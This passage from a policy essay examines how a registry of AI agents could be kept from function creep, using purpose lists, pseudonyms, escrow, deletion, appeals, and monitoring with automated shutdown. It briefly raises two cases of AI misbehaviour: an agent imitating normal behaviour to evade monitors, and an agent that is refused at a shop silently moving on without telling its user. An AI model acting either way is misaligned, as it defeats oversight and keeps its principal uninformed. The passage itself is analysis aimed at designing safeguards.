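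A later law can also override the registry's list. EU rules require banks to look for money laundering, so banks search their customers' ordinary payments for signs of crime. Emanuilov and colleagues argue that this duty leaves purpose limitation with no effect. As agents make more payments, the same duty could extend to records of what they bought and for whom. This is a prediction, but it wouldn't require changing the registry's list.

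Safeguards in older systems have had mixed results. Bans on employer credit checks helped some people in debt but pushed employers towards other signals, and India's Parliament let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar again within a year of the court ruling against them. A closed list of permitted uses also forbids good uses that nobody thought of, so it should allow audits from the start.

A list of permitted uses is easier to enforce when the record is small. In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, Biega and Finck found that data-driven systems could technically work with much less data than they use now, though they also identified practical obstacles. A registry that exists only to trace agents doesn't need to store complaint totals, and if nobody calculates those totals, an insurer can't buy them.

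The rules could also cover what companies build from the data. The Oxford Internet Institute describes a project by the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff to register, monitor and, where necessary, restrict the purposes for which companies use AI models. Such controls might apply to an insurer that trained a pricing model on agents' records and then deleted the records.

### Deletion, notice and appeal

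Deleting an old record prevents anyone from reading it, except those who have already copied it. Sweden's experience with old loan defaults suggests that deletion can help people find work, while the American rule for bankruptcies may take effect too late to matter. Chishti and colleagues instead give recent work more weight, which leaves old records available. An insurer could still count a three-year-old complaint in full, even if it hardly affects the score a marketplace calculates.

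Some frauds take years to discover. To allow for this, a registry could delete ratings after a year but keep the sealed link between a pseudonym and its principal for as long as victims can sue.

Notice and appeal make it harder for a new use to spread undetected, though they don't prevent the use itself. A notice sent to an agent may never reach a person. If a shop tells an agent that it was refused because of its record, the agent may try the next shop without telling the user. The notice should therefore be passed on to the user, through the operator or the registry if the shop knows only a pseudonym. Fraudsters will also learn from it what gave them away, so an investigator may need permission to delay it.

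The older systems give little reason for optimism about appeals. Many rejected job applicants never learn that their credit was the reason, and few of the Uber drivers whom the Minnesota non-profit helped got their accounts back. Chishti and colleagues' design does include a field for later disputes and reversals, so a successful appeal could be recorded. Anyone who had already copied the record would still need to update their copy.

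### Regular reviews and limits in software

Koops wants the people who run a system to review its purpose regularly and defend any change in public. For an agent registry, a new type of reader or a new consequence for the people in it would be a sensible trigger for a review. If the registry's managers wanted to admit insurers, they would have to explain why a tool for tracing fraud should affect the price of home insurance. But they may also be the ones who would make money from the change. Eurodac's critics had a public debate of this kind, and the EU expanded the database anyway.

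Emanuilov and colleagues propose to make reviews harder to skip by building purpose limits into the software. For a crime prediction system, developers and police would agree in advance on the data it needs. The software would accept only those types and sources of data and work only on the kinds of crime it was meant for. If a use raised doubts, the system would pause until people had checked whether that use was compatible with the original purpose, necessary and proportionate. Similarly, an agent registry could check whether an identifier is valid but have no function that lists all of one person's agents.

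Kornweitz, who attributes the proposal to Fantin and Vogiatzoglou, replies that it assumes benevolent use and complete control over a system's effects. In his view, the belief that designers can control how people use a system makes function creep possible. He adds that a pause can harm people, such as someone who needs the system to process their data before an office will issue a document.

Kornweitz is right about control if the registry's owner can rewrite the software, since an owner who wants to sell to insurers can remove the pause. The limit is stronger if the owner can't lift it alone, for example because revealing a name takes two keys and an independent escrow service holds one of them. This requires only that the two organisations don't collude, not that everyone is benevolent. Designers could avoid much of the harm from pauses by stopping only the new use, so that an agent renewing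 a prescription doesn't have to wait while the registry considers an insurer's request. Emanuilov and colleagues didn't test their proposal, so it is unclear how often such a system would stop something it shouldn't.

### Constraining agents in advance

Hu and colleagues would largely replace reputation with limits that apply while an agent is working. Their plan has three parts:

- **Configuration binding** ties an agent's identity to its exact model, instructions, tools and memory. Any change resets its reputation and triggers a new evaluation. A cryptographic proof could show that nothing has changed without revealing trade secrets.
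- **Monitoring** compares what the agent does with its declared limits and with its usual pattern of behaviour.
- **Automated intervention** restricts, isolates or shuts down an agent that departs from them.

Limiting what an agent can do removes one reason to keep scores. If a shopping agent can't spend more than $120, the shop doesn't need to know whether the agent overspent last year. But monitoring software has to keep a record of an agent's usual behaviour to recognise unusual behaviour, and an insurer would find that record at least as useful as a rating.

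Advance limits also control an agent more directly than a score does. If the company that calculates a score begins to penalise refund claims, shops can ignore the score and users can still make the claims. But if the company that runs the monitoring forbids refund claims, the agent can't make one at all, and the user may find out only afterwards. The effect also depends heavily on who sets the limits. A buyer who chooses a $120 limit is controlling her own agent, but if a payment network sets a limit for every agent, it controls what its customers can do.

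Hu and colleagues accept that such limits may stifle innovation and autonomy, but consider the trade-off unavoidable. They leave several problems open. One is how fine-grained configuration binding should be, since an agent's memory can change with every conversation and strict binding would require constant re-evaluation. Agents might also learn to imitate normal behaviour, and nobody has studied how the three parts would work together.

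Monitoring would probably have missed the ticket fraud because the agent advertised tickets and took payments, as its owner had declared it would. The owner lied about having tickets, and the buyers would still need a way to find him.

### The investigator and the insurer

Suppose the registry uses pairwise pseudonyms, an escrow service holds the names, and a law contains the short list of permitted uses. The investigation could then go as follows:

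1. The buyers report the fraud. Each has a receipt signed under a different pseudonym.
2. The investigator shows a judge the receipts and evidence that no tickets arrived. The judge allows the registry to check these 40 identifiers and no others.
3. The registry finds that all 40 belong to the same principal, and the escrow service releases his name. It reveals nothing about what his other agents bought.
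4. The registry logs the request and informs the man once this can no longer harm the investigation.

The home insurer asks the same registry for complaints about its applicants' agents. It can't show that any of the agents caused harm, and pricing home insurance isn't on the list, so the registry refuses. The insurer could still try to get the information in other ways.

| What the insurer tries | What stands in its way | Weakness |
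|---|---|---|
| Buying complaint files from shops and matching them | Pairwise pseudonyms | Names and delivery addresses may match anyway |
| Reading ratings on a public ledger | A legal ban on using them | A regulator would struggle to detect the use |
| Offering a discount to applicants who share their records | A ban that also covers volunteered records, like New York's law on credit history | Applicants with good records lose the discount |
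| Asking the legislature to add home insurance to the list | A public debate | The legislature may agree |

Court-controlled escrow and the closed list provide most of the protection here because they distinguish between the two requests by purpose. The pseudonyms mainly stop the insurer from bypassing the registry. A spending cap might have reduced the buyers' losses, and separate records for each type of task would have shown that the complaints were about ticket sales, but neither would have stopped the insurer from reading the complaints. Deletion would leave the insurer less to read, but the records would have to be kept long enough for the investigator to act.

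An insurer that covers an agent's own mistakes might have a better claim to the record than the home insurer, because the losses the agent has caused are relevant to the price. Legislators could add that one pricing decision to the list and require the applicant's consent. If they wrote only "insurance", the home insurer could use the record too.
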